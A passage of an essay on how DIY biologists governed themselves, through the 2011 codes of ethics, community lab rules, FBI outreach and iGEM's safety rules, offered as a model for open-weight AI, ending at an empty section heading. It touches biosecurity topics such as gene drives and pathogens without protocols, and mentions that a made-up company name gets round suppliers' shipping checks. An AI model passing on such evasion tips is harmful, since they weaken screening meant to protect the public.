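# DIY biology's codes of ethics and self-governance as a model for open AI

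## Amateur biology and its two codes of ethics

Do-it-yourself biology, or DIYbio, is biology that people do outside universities, companies and government laboratories, at home or in a community lab. Community labs are shared laboratories open to the public, and two early ones are Genspace in Brooklyn and BioCurious in Silicon Valley. Keulartz and van den Belt (2016), in *DIY-Bio*, describe a mix of enthusiasts, students and trained scientists. They date the movement from 2008 and count 72 local groups on its main website, about half of them in the United States and Canada. The story they retell of Kay Aull's laboratory gives a fair idea of the scale of the work. In 2009 Aull set it up in a bedroom closet for about $1,000, with a rice cooker for distilling water and a second-hand DNA-copying machine that cost $59 on eBay. Her father had hemochromatosis, a hereditary disease, and she wanted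 to know whether she carried the mutation, which she did.

The main website for amateur biologists is DIYbio.org, which Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started in 2008 or 2009, depending on the account. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) gives the later date and quotes Bobe's reason for founding the site, which was that amateurs needed a focal point for questions too big for any one of them, above all safety and regulation. American oversight of biology mostly depends on who funds the work and where it is done. The National Institutes of Health oversee research that has federal funding or takes place at academic institutions that receive it. The Food and Drug Administration has no authority over treatments that people make without products from interstate commerce. Someone growing harmless bacteria in a kitchen is largely free of federal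 oversight. (Germany is stricter and bans gene editing outside licensed laboratories.) Most amateurs were left with self-governance, the rules and norms that a community makes and upholds itself without legal compulsion.

DIYbio comes up in arguments about open AI because both put capable tools in the hands of people with no employer, funder or ethics committee to oversee them. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, and the developer cannot take back a copy once someone has it. DIYbio and open AI also share some roots. Keulartz and van den Belt call DIYbio a direct translation of free-software and hacking practices into genes and cells, with the same attachment to sharing, decentralisation and free access to tools. Amateur biologists faced the problem of oversight first, and their record covers well over a decade. An optimist can read it as evidence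 that voluntary norms suffice when the authorities act as partners. A sceptic can reply that norms work only where someone can withhold something participants want, or that the record proves little because amateurs could not have done great harm anyway.

### How the codes came about

According to its *Safety* page, DIYbio.org was founded partly to build frameworks for good practice "in advance of widespread activity". The page cites ham radio, rocketry and other hobbies that had developed their own ethical codes. The Synthetic Biology Project at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, joined as a partner, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation provided funding. A code of ethics was first on the list, ahead of safety norms and shared resources.

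Delegates drafted the codes quickly. According to the call for delegates in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *DIYbio Continental Congress 2011* (2011), DIYbio.org planned two one-day meetings of about ten to twelve people, with each active regional group nominating one or two. The morning was for presentations, a workshop on the future of DIYbio and a guest talk on the purpose of codes, which left about four hours after lunch to write and discuss the code. According to DIYbio.org's *Codes*, the European congress met in May 2011 at the London School of Economics, with participants from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland. Its stated goal was an "aspirational" code. The North American congress met in San Francisco in July, a month later than planned, with participants from six groups: ARC in Houston, BioBridge in San Francisco, BioCurious, BOSSLab in Boston, Genspace and LA Biohackers.

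About two dozen people wrote the codes, if both meetings kept to their planned size, for a network that DIYbio.org put at more than 2,000. In July 2011 one amateur complained that the process was far too private and did not represent the primary community, which was online. The amateur argued that a single lab could set binding rules for its own members, but a closed meeting of labs could not speak for everyone on a mailing list. DIYbio.org had promised to post the proceedings online for feedback, so the complaint about privacy was a little harsh. The objection about representation was harder to answer, and it came up again two years later, when Bobe (2013), in *Report on Governing Amateur Biology and Codes of Ethics*, told the mailing list about an academic report that had recognised the codes. Bryan Bishop, another member, objected that people kept misrepresenting the codes as covering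 all biohackers, and asked how delegates could speak for individuals who belonged to no group. Bishop had the stronger argument, and Bobe gave way on the wording, saying that "participants" was a better term and that "delegation is loaded".

### The two texts side by side

Both codes are short enough to fit on a postcard. The table shows slightly shortened versions of the *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) and the *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) side by side.

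| Principle | North American (July 2011) | European (May 2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Promote citizen science and decentralised access to biotechnology | Same wording |
| Transparency | Share ideas, knowledge and data | Share ideas, knowledge, data and also results |
| Education | Engage the public about biology, biotechnology "and their possibilities" | Help educate the public about biotechnology, "its benefits and implications" |
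| Safety | "Adopt safe practices" | Same wording |
| Peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "should" serve only peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "must" serve only peaceful purposes |
| Environment | Respect the environment | No such clause |
| Tinkering | Tinkering leads to insight, and insight to innovation | No such clause |
| Modesty | No such clause | "Know you don't know everything" |
| Community | No such clause | Listen carefully to concerns and questions, and answer honestly |
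| Respect | No such clause | Respect humans and all living systems |
| Responsibility | No such clause | Recognise how complex living systems are, and our responsibility towards them |
| Accountability | No such clause | Remain accountable for your actions and for upholding the code |

The North American code lists open access first and safety fourth, while the European code lists transparency first and safety second. The North American clause on tinkering is odd for a code of ethics because it is a claim about where innovation comes from, not a duty. Most of the clauses the Europeans added are duties to other people or to living things.

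The innovation clause in one code and the modesty clause in the other may reflect a cultural difference. Keulartz and van den Belt find California's techno-libertarian outlook much weaker in Europe, where few amateur groups try to turn their work into companies. The clauses are limited evidence of this, though, because about a dozen people wrote each code in an afternoon, and one persuasive participant could have put a clause in or kept it out. The European code's "must" is stricter than the other code's "should", but the difference is only one of tone, since neither group attached any consequence to a breach.

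DIYbio.org never merged the two drafts, and its *DIYbio Code of Ethics* page records no formal revision of either since 2011. DIYbio.org invites readers to adopt, adapt and remix both. The North American draft includes a link for "forking" it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which means making a copy and changing it independently. This is in the spirit of free software, but it also lets a group that dislikes the clause on peaceful purposes delete it and keep the rest.

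Two of the shared clauses deal directly with danger. The safety clause, which is three words long, concerns biosafety, the prevention of accidental harm. The clause on peaceful purposes concerns biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse. Neither gives guidance on which organisms to avoid, how to dispose of waste, or whom to ask. Amateurs were capable of working at that level of detail. The *Biohacking Code of Conduct* of London Hackspace, a hobbyist workshop, lists members' ideas, such as asking another group's opinion before an experiment, requiring an ethical induction, writing disposal guidelines, and allowing people to test themselves but not to advertise tests to others. Another suggestion was "don't summon something you can't dismiss".

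Neither congress provided for membership, monitoring or penalties. The Europeans asked people to remain accountable for upholding the code, but did not say to whom. In 2016 Josiah Zayner, whose company The Odin sells gene-editing kits to amateurs, was running a campaign that an article on DIYbio governance called "worrisome" because it did not seem to comply with the DIYbio.org code. Koeng (2016), in *Governance*, opened a thread about the article on the mailing list. A member called Pieter replied that Zayner's venture embodied DIYbio better than a code from 2011 did, and doubted that the "together" who had agreed on the code still included everybody. There was no body to settle the matter. The following year Zayner injected himself with CRISPR-edited DNA on a livestream, in an unsuccessful attempt to grow muscle.

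### Advice, a handbook and house rules

Amateurs and their partners later specified what "safe practices" might mean. Their first attempt was a free advice service, Ask a Biosafety Expert, which Bobe (2013) announced in *Ask a Biosafety Expert* in January 2013 after more than a year of preparation. It had a team of three experts and a grant from the Wilson Center. According to DIYbio.org's *How It Works*, anyone could submit a question online, anonymously if they liked, and volunteer professionals answered a selection, which the site published. Anonymity made it easy to ask questions but hard to answer them, because, as the organisers admit in the closure notice, also titled *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, they often had little information about the person's workspace, "and context matters a lot".

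The safety service ended because of the cost of liability insurance, according to Mehlman and colleagues. This cost is an obstacle for any volunteer body that advises strangers on hazardous work, since the adviser may face a claim if someone gets hurt. The two American associations for amateur rocketry have partly solved the problem by offering liability insurance to their members, but this approach requires an organisation with members.

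DIYbio.org became a registered nonprofit in 2014, but Mehlman and colleagues write that it "essentially ceased operations in 2018". According to the organisation's own history, *About DIYbio.org*, it launched DIYbiosphere that year, an open successor hosted on GitHub, because the community had outgrown a single web page of local groups. These accounts are compatible, since a directory can continue without staff but safety questions need someone to answer them.

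The next statement of ethics came from the Global Community Bio Summit, a yearly conference that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017. Its third meeting produced *Community Ethics* (2019), a list of twelve principles, each followed by questions for local discussion. One question under safety is "How do we embrace safe practices within unconventional contexts?" Under accountability, participants asked how they would hold each other accountable, which the codes of 2011 had left open. The organisers present the principles as a consensus, but the drafting process suggests a looser agreement. Attendees wrote their convictions on sticky notes, and a self-selected group of between four and eight people spent six hours trying to distil them. The group settled on questions because it found differences it could not reconcile. Applicants to later summits had to agree to the document,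 though it is not obvious what agreeing to a list of questions commits them to.

Todd Kuiken, who had led the Wilson Center's work on amateurs, and Dan Grushkin, a co-founder of Genspace, used a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to develop best practices for community labs. In 2019 the grant also funded a three-day biosafety "boot camp", which they held with ABSA, the largest international association of biosafety professionals. In October 2020 they and several co-authors released the *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, which is some 250 pages long and open to revision. The handbook advises each lab to appoint at least one person to screen projects, with a committee to help, and to recruit outside experts for cases beyond its competence. It also tells labs how to handle desperate patients who write in hoping for a cheap cure (ignore the inquiry, decline with compassion, or refer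 the person to professionals). It gives no specific guidance on newer gene-editing methods such as CRISPR, on the ground that the biosafety requirements were still unclear. The handbook came nine years after the codes' three-word instruction on safety, and although amateurs governed themselves in those years, others paid for it for much of that time.

Community labs had more binding rules. Mehlman and colleagues report that BioCurious requires members to submit every protocol to its safety group and to declare all reagents before bringing them in. It limits projects to biosafety level 1, the category for work without significant risk to people or the environment, unless it specifically notes otherwise. Members may not take human samples or inject anyone, and genetically modified material has to stay in the lab that made it. Most community labs keep to level 1, although Counter Culture Labs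 in California allows level 2, where the hazards can be moderate.

The lab can enforce these rules because it owns the bench and can deny access to anyone who ignores them. The bench is an example of a control point, a place where someone can refuse or withdraw what a user needs. But the lab can't control work done elsewhere, and a person who loses access to the bench may still be able to work in a kitchen. Mehlman and colleagues knew of only one remaining place where people working alone could ask for advice, an online platform called Just One Giant Lab.

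Mehlman and colleagues nonetheless judge self-governance adequate for now, partly because there are "no reports of dangerous lapses" in community labs. But nobody collects such reports, and amateurs have no duty to make them, so the absence of reports is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be in aviation. They seem to recognize this gap, since they propose an ethical obligation to report rogue experiments.

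### The norms in use: Just One Giant Lab

The best test of all this came during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three longstanding DIY biologists launched Just One Giant Lab in 2019 as a platform for open science across borders, and in early 2020 it became the main online hub for amateurs who wanted to work on tests, treatments and vaccines. In late March its chat workspace had about 600 active members and nearly 2,000 registered users. For *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023) searched the platform's public chat channels for March to August 2020, analysed about 1,300 pages of material, and then interviewed 31 people: thirteen who had dealt with biosafety, twelve who had worked on projects, and six leaders of the platform.

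Some members were worried early on because people were proposing to swab surfaces for the virus, which would have meant carrying it back into their own workspaces. On 11 March Thomas Landrain, a co-founder and the chief executive, suggested a biosafety board, and by early April ten volunteers had formed one and published fifteen pages of guidelines. These prohibited offering tests to the general public, and human or animal testing without prior approval. The board could move fast because most of its members knew each other from earlier biosafety work, and they had a draft of the handbook to draw on and a former president of ABSA to consult. The optimist has a good case here, because a decade of workshops and partnerships had produced people who knew what to do.

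The board then had to decide how much authority it would have. Some members wanted it to approve projects and turn dangerous ones away, as a university committee would. Most preferred to advise. They thought participants would resent compulsion and leave, or doubted their own right to impose it. A real review system would also have needed procedures for approvals, violations and appeals, which nobody had time to build, and a board that approves a project may be liable for it. One member feared that formal responsibility would scare off the professionals the board hoped to recruit. So the board advised, and the platform's leaders continued to make decisions about exclusion. Their code of conduct, which every new member had to accept, dealt with harassment, violence and trolling but did not make ignoring the biosafety guidelines grounds for removal.

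Board members and leaders suspected that nobody read the guidelines, and some said they could hardly find the document themselves. Yet nine of the twelve project participants knew of it. Eight of the twelve held small grants from the platform, worth several thousand dollars each, and to apply they had to tick a box saying that they had read the guidelines and would follow them. All eight knew of the guidelines, compared with only one of the four others. Twelve people is a tiny sample, and those who apply for grants are probably more attentive to begin with, but the difference is striking and favours the sceptic's view that norms spread best when attached to something people want.

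However, none of the twelve mentioned using the guidelines. Some were writing software or teaching materials and had no use for them. Most projects ran out of time and volunteers before they reached a stage where biosafety mattered. The few that got further were led by experienced biologists who, in the board's view, already worked safely. One board member said, "I think probably everybody who needed them, knew." The platform's experience therefore doesn't show whether written norms would restrain a careless person with a workable project.

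It came closest with RaDVaC, a group that had published instructions for making and self-administering a COVID-19 vaccine. RaDVaC showed interest in joining the platform in late 2020. By then the board had stopped discussing the platform's biosafety questions, and no one had posted in its public channel for months. Leaders of the platform and two board members held an informal video call with the group instead of a formal review, and the group's members then stopped posting on the platform. People involved describe the outcome differently: one said the platform "shut down" RaDVaC, another that it declined to go along with the group but did not kick it out. Two interviewees said the guidelines made a refusal possible, but another, who had been on the call, did not mention them as a reason. Wexler and colleagues conclude that the guidelines gave the leaders a standard to cite, but acknowledge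 that the platform might have refused without them.

Wexler and colleagues attribute the platform's power to its control over access to its network and grant money. RaDVaC could do without either, and its instructions were already on its own website. They warn that people whom a community turns away may carry on in more isolated settings, with less support and less influence from those who take safety seriously.

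## Partnership or enforceable rules: the FBI and iGEM

The FBI could not withhold lab space, grants or membership from amateur biologists, but it could search their homes, and its early dealings with them went badly. In 2004 it pursued Steven Kurtz, an artist who kept a DNA-copying machine and some harmless soil bacteria in his house. In *The Worry of Biohacking*, Zimmer (2009) called the experience Kafkaesque and described it as the only time anyone had faced arrest and charges for biohacking. Mehlman and colleagues record raids on basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008, on suspicion of dangerous chemicals. Amateurs who heard about the raids had good reason to keep quiet about their own equipment.

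By the time of the second raid, the bureau was already changing its approach. In 2006 it set up a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, which covers biological, nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons. Edward You, the agent who led its outreach on synthetic biology, said in a 2017 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that each of the 56 American field offices has at least one specially trained coordinator. Coordinators head the investigation after an attack, but they also get to know local universities, companies and amateur labs beforehand. In 2009 the FBI made contact with DIYbio and began to sponsor iGEM (International Genetically Engineered Machine), a yearly contest in which teams, mostly of students, engineer organisms.

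In June 2012, the FBI held its largest gathering of amateurs up to that point in Walnut Creek, near San Francisco. The bureau paid for people's travel, and guests came from as far away as Indonesia. According to a rough live transcript on diyhpl.us, a website that hosts amateurs' meeting notes, officials told the guests they were partners, not a threat, and that more regulation was the last thing the FBI wanted. The welcome packs included collectible cards about bacteria and viruses.

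The FBI could also help community labs deal with other authorities. In diyhpl.us' *security issues session*, a transcript of one of the panels, the San Francisco coordinator Sean Donahue gave the example of a burglary at a community lab. Local police who found unfamiliar biological equipment might panic, and the lab could end up in Kurtz's position. A coordinator who knew the lab could vouch for it. Donahue added that members of Congress and others were angry about unregulated amateurs, and that the FBI could now answer that it was talking to the amateurs. The bureau had already helped Genspace with the local fire and health authorities.

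### The case for a neighbourhood watch

You's argument starts from a difference between biology and nuclear physics. A nuclear weapon takes rare, closely regulated material and rare expertise, so the authorities know what to guard. Many dangerous organisms occur in nature, and anyone can buy most laboratory equipment. Officials also can't predict where the science will go next, but the people who work in a lab can, and they are the first to notice if a colleague starts asking odd questions or ordering odd supplies. They are much more likely to report it if they already know and trust the person they would call. The aim, You told CTC, was a "neighborhood watch" in which "do no harm" became "not on my watch".

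The FBI's Edward You said that scientists had reported potential crimes very quickly when they came across any, but he gave no examples and was speaking of the scientific community as a whole. He said amateur labs had produced "no identified threats" but had given the FBI information about where the technology was heading.

Donahue advised labs to judge for themselves whom to admit, and to call the coordinator if they were extremely worried or if someone was working with a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins under special federal control. The FBI would then run basic checks, such as whether the person had a criminal record. Donahue mentioned a man whom Genspace had turned away because his research didn't fit the lab, and said that he had done nothing bad. Donahue admitted that there was no definitive line for when to call. This flexibility suits a lab that wants advice, but it could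 also lead to an FBI check on an eccentric member because colleagues are nervous.

In *Becoming biohackers*, Charisius, Friebe and Karberg (2013) describe an FBI meeting at Walnut Creek that they attended as amateur biologists. An agent presented the case of "Deb", who smuggled castor beans (the source of the poison ricin) into a community lab and picked political arguments with its members. The audience had to decide whether to report her, and the FBI's answer was yes. On the next slide, Deb had left the lab to work secretly at home, where agents arrested her. When someone asked whether there had ever been a real Deb, Nathaniel Head, the agent who had organised the meeting, said no.

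An attendee's notes from an FBI meeting a year earlier, on diyhpl.us (2011), mention one real investigation, of someone working with lentiviruses in an apartment. (Lentiviruses include HIV, and biologists use modified ones to carry genes into cells.) The district attorney declined to prosecute. One such case is very little for a national programme to have turned up, and it makes the programme hard to evaluate. The FBI's records would look the same whether the outreach had prevented an attack or nobody in the amateur labs had been planning one.

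### Objections to the "new FBI"

Some amateurs disliked the arrangement whether or not it worked. Rüdiger Trojok, one of Germany's most active biohackers, told Charisius and colleagues that it was reminiscent of the Stasi, the East German secret police, and that biohacking was "a civilian business". Yet Trojok and Lisa Thalheim of Berlin had drafted their own scheme of rules, with moratoria on certain experiments, a registration system and voluntary inspections of amateurs' labs by other amateurs. When they presented it at the London School of Economics in 2011, some of the audience found it too restrictive. It was much stricter than the code that European amateurs adopted there that year. So at least some of the Europeans who distrusted the FBI wanted more oversight than the Americans who welcomed the bureau, as long as amateurs did the overseeing.

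The anthropologist Michael Scroggins was also at Walnut Creek. In *DIYbio and the "New FBI"*, Scroggins reports that agents stood up one after another to say they worked for the "new FBI", and compares their fervour to testimony in an evangelical church. Where the old FBI broke down doors, the new one collected and classified information about threats it expected, so it wanted to get to know people. In Scroggins's account, the friendliness was sincere but was also a way of gathering intelligence, and amateurs who accepted a free trip to California were helping with it.

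Accounts differ on how closely the FBI watched amateur biologists. An FBI spokeswoman told Charisius and colleagues that the bureau had no biohacker lab under surveillance or investigation. Mehlman and colleagues write that the directorate continues to monitor amateur biology, and that the FBI has sent observers to meetings, conferences and labs since 2009. Both accounts could be right if "surveillance" means wiretaps and "monitoring" means attending events. The amateurs seem to have taken it in good humour. Jason Bobe joked in 2010 that 30 per cent of the people on DIYbio.org's mailing list were spammers and the rest were law enforcement.

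Megan Palmer, a biosecurity researcher at Stanford, noted in Motherboard's *Why Is The FBI Reaching Out To Student Bioengineers?* that no "triggering event" had tested the FBI's relationship with biologists. She broadly favoured the outreach, and directed a leadership programme that had received FBI support. Such an event might occur if people fell ill and biologists came under suspicion, or if biologists discovered that the FBI had been monitoring them too closely. Trust built over years of workshops could then disappear quickly, and the reports that depend on it would stop when the FBI most needed them.

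It is unclear whether the FBI still reaches out to amateurs. As early as 2014, Nathan McCorkle, who had attended the bureau's meetings, read in *The Economist* that they were annual and wondered on a mailing list whether he was no longer invited or the article was out of date (McCorkle (2014), in *diybio article in the economist*). The coordinators are still at work. K-State's *Explore academic biosecurity in interactive workshop led by FBI experts* (2025) advertised free full-day sessions at Kansas State University that October, with the coordinator programme among the topics. But those sessions were for students, faculty, researchers and staff, who already have a biosafety office.

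### Who deserves credit for the codes

Edward You told CTC that amateurs developed a sense of civic responsibility through the FBI's engagement and went on to write their international code of ethics. The dates are consistent with this claim. The FBI had been in touch with DIYbio since 2009. At the start of April 2011, before the European congress was due to meet on 8 May, Lempinen (2011) described the FBI's joint outreach with the American Association for the Advancement of Science in *FBI, AAAS Collaborate on Ambitious Outreach to Biotech Researchers and DIY Biologists*.

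According to DIYbio.org, the codes grew out of its founding aims and backing from the Wilson Center and the Sloan Foundation. Todd Kuiken of the Wilson Center told the Walnut Creek panel that the idea was to get ahead of slow-moving regulators and show them that amateurs were not rogue actors. The FBI provided an official audience in July 2011, when Bobe and Kuiken presented the work at its meeting. Their list of principles, according to the notes on diyhpl.us, included biosafety officers for each group. The North American draft has no such clause. One participant objected that the code would mislead law enforcement about whom it represented.

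So You's version gives the FBI too much credit. The bureau probably made a code more worth having, but amateurs had the idea themselves and had funding from elsewhere to carry it out.

### Would binding rules drive amateurs underground?

Mehlman and colleagues make the main argument for relying on partnership alone, which is that heavier regulation would make experimenters more likely to go underground and take risks that fewer people knew about. They quote the opposite view from Landrain and colleagues, who wrote that DIYbio still had to find an active and "above all, *binding*" way to deal with safety. Yet even Landrain found it hard to impose binding rules on the volunteers at Just One Giant Lab, where only grant applicants had to pledge to follow the guidelines.

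Some evidence on the underground argument comes from countries with different laws. For *Make your own laboratory* (2025), Eireiner interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. Canadians talked openly about their home labs, while people in Germany and Britain were more reserved about home experiments and some avoided the subject. Canada has the most permissive rules of the three, so this is roughly what Mehlman and colleagues would predict. But Eireiner also connects Canadian openness to a North American fondness for garage entrepreneurs, and she recruited largely through events and referrals, which are likely to miss people who hide their work.

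The British evidence is weaker. *diy biology a risk in the making*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, links the closure of several British community labs to notification rules, beginning with a 2014 requirement to tell the regulator about any genetic modification. But according to the essay, the scene peaked in 2016 or 2017, so it kept growing for at least two years under that requirement. Eireiner found that British membership fell after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither source shows that anyone kept working in secret.

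Canada's example also offers an answer to Trojok, since it suggests that the authorities can act as partners without sending the police. Its public health agency hosted national summits for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020, and many of Eireiner's interviewees said they had made lasting connections there.

Mehlman and colleagues describe several options between partnership and compulsion. Amateur radio operators in the United States need a federal licence, but licensed volunteers write and run the exams. Buyers of biological reagents could be licensed the same way, with a consortium of community labs as the examiner. Many suppliers already agree to ship only to "valid business locations", but experimenters say that a made-up company name gets round this, because nobody checks. Mehlman and colleagues would start with a voluntary review board that had no power to forbid anything. As an incentive,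 amateurs who submitted projects could get liability insurance, and ideally courts would presume that anyone who followed the board's advice had acted reasonably.

Community labs had worked out for themselves that they could use incentives. At Walnut Creek, Ellen Jorgensen of Genspace said that the lab tried to have resources good enough that people would want to work there, which she called "a carrot."

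### How iGEM attaches conditions

iGEM has much bigger carrots. *Meeting report*, a 2025 account of the competition, explains that teams receive a kit of standard genetic parts and access to DNA synthesis through partner companies. They plan in the spring, do their laboratory work in the summer and present the results at a gathering called the Jamboree in the autumn. *iGEM 2021* counts 350 projects and 7,314 participants in that year's competition, and the Public Health Agency of Canada (2026) puts the 2025 event in Paris at more than 400 teams. A team that breaks the safety rules can lose its place after most of a year's work.

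The rules centre on the white list, which sets out what teams may use without asking. The table summarises the version in iGEM's *White List* (2021), and the last cell adds two general prohibitions from iGEM's wider policies.

| | Free to use | Ask first | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Listed ones, such as baker's yeast and harmless laboratory *E. coli* | Everything not listed | Whole organisms from the two most dangerous of four risk groups; large amounts of the COVID-19 virus |
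| Parts (genes, proteins and other components) | Listed ones, including most of those in iGEM's own registry | Everything not listed | Any part from the most dangerous risk group |
| Activities | Everything not listed as needing permission | Listed ones, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more drug-resistant | Release into the environment; experiments on humans |

Activities have the opposite default from materials. A team must ask before using an unfamiliar organism, but it may do something unfamiliar with a familiar organism unless iGEM has put that activity on the list. iGEM would find it hard to do otherwise, because nobody can list every harmless thing students might try in a lab. But this means iGEM has to spot new kinds of danger before its teams do.

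A team asks permission by filling in a short form called a Check-In. iGEM's *Safety Check-In* (2021) encourages students to complete it themselves rather than leave it to their instructors, and promises most replies within a few days. The team can begin work with the material once the Safety and Security Committee emails its approval. The requirement covers everything a team handles, including organisms used only for testing and left out of the final design. iGEM may add items to the white list during a season but does not remove any until the season ends, so a team won't need new permission mid-season for an organism that was already on the list.

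Every team also completes a safety and security form twice per cycle, describing the project, its risks and how it will manage them. iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2019) require an instructor or the team's main contact to sign it. Professional biosafety reviewers then look for hazards the team missed, and they can check the form against the website where each team must document its work. Under iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2019), not following the safety rules can lead to immediate disqualification.

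iGEM revises all this regularly. iGEM's *White List* (2018) banned human and primate cell lines that might contain pathogens. By 2021 that entry had left the list of banned items and the COVID-19 virus had joined it. The 2021 list has no entry for AI design tools, though later rules may differ.

### The Minnesota gene drive

*iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student team got through all of these checks in 2016 with a gene drive, a technology that iGEM already considered worrying. A gene drive is a genetic change that biases inheritance so that far more than the usual half of offspring receive it. In principle, a few altered mosquitoes could spread a trait through a whole wild population and across borders, with no obvious way to reverse it.

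iGEM had discussed gene drives at its annual safety meeting in September 2015 and assumed that it had several years to write a policy. It had much less. Only 11 months passed between a key paper showing that a drive could work in yeast and a project by students at the University of Minnesota. The students tried to build a drive that would delete a gene from yeast and turn it red. They also designed a second drive to restore the gene, which they could switch on with an antibiotic. They got some of the components to work but not the whole drive.

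The team filled in the general safety form, and a certified professional reviewed it and raised no concerns. iGEM screened for dangers such as pathogens, invasive species and export-controlled materials, and the students' work with yeast involved none of these. iGEM also relied on universities to oversee their own teams. But the biosafety office at Minnesota did not require gene drives to be reported, and nobody had told it about this one. iGEM found out about the gene drive when the team arrived to present its work.

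Nobody was harmed, and leading researchers in the field did not think the project was dangerous. The students had thought about the ethics and built in a safeguard, and they were surprised by how much scrutiny they got. iGEM still counts the episode as a near miss. The case suggests that enforceable rules are not enough, because iGEM could have disqualified the team at any time, but that power was useless while it didn't know what the team was doing.

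iGEM did react quickly. Members of its safety committee drafted a policy at the Jamboree itself in October 2016, and iGEM published it the following February. Gene drives now needed a special exception. A team had to convince the committee that its work was safe and contained, and join a conference call with an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator. Failure to declare a drive became grounds for disqualification.

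Three teams declared gene drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018, but all six were mistaken. Some were inserting a gene-cutting enzyme at random places in the genome, and others were working with body cells, whose genes are not passed to offspring. The 2017 definition partly caused the confusion, since it could cover almost any project that built such an enzyme into an organism capable of sexual reproduction. The 2019 version stated that the purpose of a drive is to bias inheritance, and it excluded both of the common mistakes. While writing their paper, Millett and colleagues noticed that readers could take the new list of enzymes as complete, so they had "not limited to" added.

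The false alarms are mildly encouraging. Teams that were unsure spoke up because declaring a harmless project meant some paperwork, while hiding a real gene drive could get them disqualified. The incentives are different in the FBI's neighbourhood watch, where the person who reports a concern is usually not the one who has to answer questions about it.

No team declared a gene drive between the 2019 revision and the paper's publication in 2022. Millett and colleagues suggest that the high bar and the extra work may have put students off, in which case the policy worked more as a deterrent than as a review. A team may also have built one without declaring it. Millett and colleagues acknowledge that many teams don't know iGEM's rules or don't follow them, which is why reviewers read the project websites as well as the forms.

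Most of this evidence comes from iGEM. Piers Millett was its vice president for safety and security, Tessa Alexanian worked on the same programme, and the rules are iGEM's own documents. The other four authors worked at universities, but not all were outsiders. They included Kuiken and Palmer, and Kuiken had sat with Millett on the FBI's security panel in 2012. Their confidence that iGEM can learn from experience therefore deserves somewhat less weight. Their account of how it missed the Minnesota project is easier to believe because it reflects badly on iGEM.

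They also acknowledge the method's limits. Few people understand gene drives well enough to review them, and iGEM was lucky to be able to consult George Church and Kevin Esvelt, who had built some of the first. A system that depends on a handful of experts may not scale. It also covers only iGEM entrants, so a student who wants to build a gene drive can skip the competition and work under the university's rules instead. In 2016, the University of Minnesota did not require anyone to report a gene drive.

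## Whether garage bioterrorism was a realistic danger

The FBI identified no threats from amateur labs. That could be because the codes and the outreach worked, or because amateurs couldn't have made anything very dangerous. The second explanation may account for much of amateur biology's safety record. The Minnesota students, for example, never got their whole gene drive to work.

Alarm about home biology predates DIYbio. In 2003 Rob Carlson, an early champion of synthetic biology (the attempt to make living things easier to engineer), opened an article with "The advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off." He thought the spread of skills was inevitable. According to *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), he had built a lab in his garage by 2005. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, described how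 the danger might follow. The field's tools and reagents would become commercial kits, colleges and perhaps high schools would train more people, and a "hacker culture" could emerge that raised the risk of "reckless or malevolent experimentation". The argument would hold even if nearly all of these hackers were harmless, since a larger group of capable people is more likely to include a dangerous one.

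Some of the predictions included dates. In 2012, *The Atlantic* published a scenario in which anonymous biohackers might kill the American president with a tailored virus in 2016. In 2008, a congressional commission predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by 2013, and that they were more likely to get a biological weapon than a nuclear one. Grushkin and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that the commission predicted a bioterrorist attack on the United States by 2013.

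### Skill as the obstacle

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris collected Carlson's and Tucker's warnings in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) to argue against them. They call such ideas "myths", meaning misleading assumptions, but don't deny that there is some threat. Their main objection is that the alarm focuses on materials and published information and ignores tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. This includes physical skills, such as steady pipetting, and the shared knowledge of teams, whose specialists can together solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

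Laboratory work depends on hands-on skills that take time to learn. Amateurs in Manchester who built their own DNA-copying machine found that the hardest part was getting the samples into a gel with a pipette, which more experienced members said had taken them weeks to learn. On one iGEM team, a student who had hoped to do laboratory work gave up after the first few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics. Professionals have the same trouble with more advanced work. The researcher Kathleen Vogel interviewed the scientists who built a working virus from its published sequence in 2002 and found that one crucial step depended on craft skills that the published protocols didn't mention.

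The history of attacks mostly supports the sceptics too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a large laboratory with an electron microscope and a scientific library, but its repeated biological attacks in the early 1990s made nobody ill. Jefferson and colleagues count three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people, all of them small. Even so, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001 infected at least 22 people and killed five. Jefferson and colleagues accept that most experts consider a small attack a real risk, but they dispute the idea that someone could start an epidemic from a garage.

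Jefferson and colleagues also notice that the alarm rests on the same claim the field's promoters make, that synthetic biology lets anyone engineer an organism. If the work still takes years of training, both the danger and the promised revolution are smaller. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye accepted the promoters' claim and described the field as an "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues reply that even professional laboratories were still struggling with every stage of the process.

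The argument from skill does not apply to everyone in DIYbio. Jefferson and colleagues themselves say that the members who do sophisticated experiments tend to be trained biologists. Lack of ability is enough to explain the clean record of beginners who can't load a gel, but not the restraint of someone with years of lab experience and a lab at home. Norms may partly explain that restraint, although very few biologists want to hurt anyone, with or without a code of ethics.

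### What amateurs were actually doing

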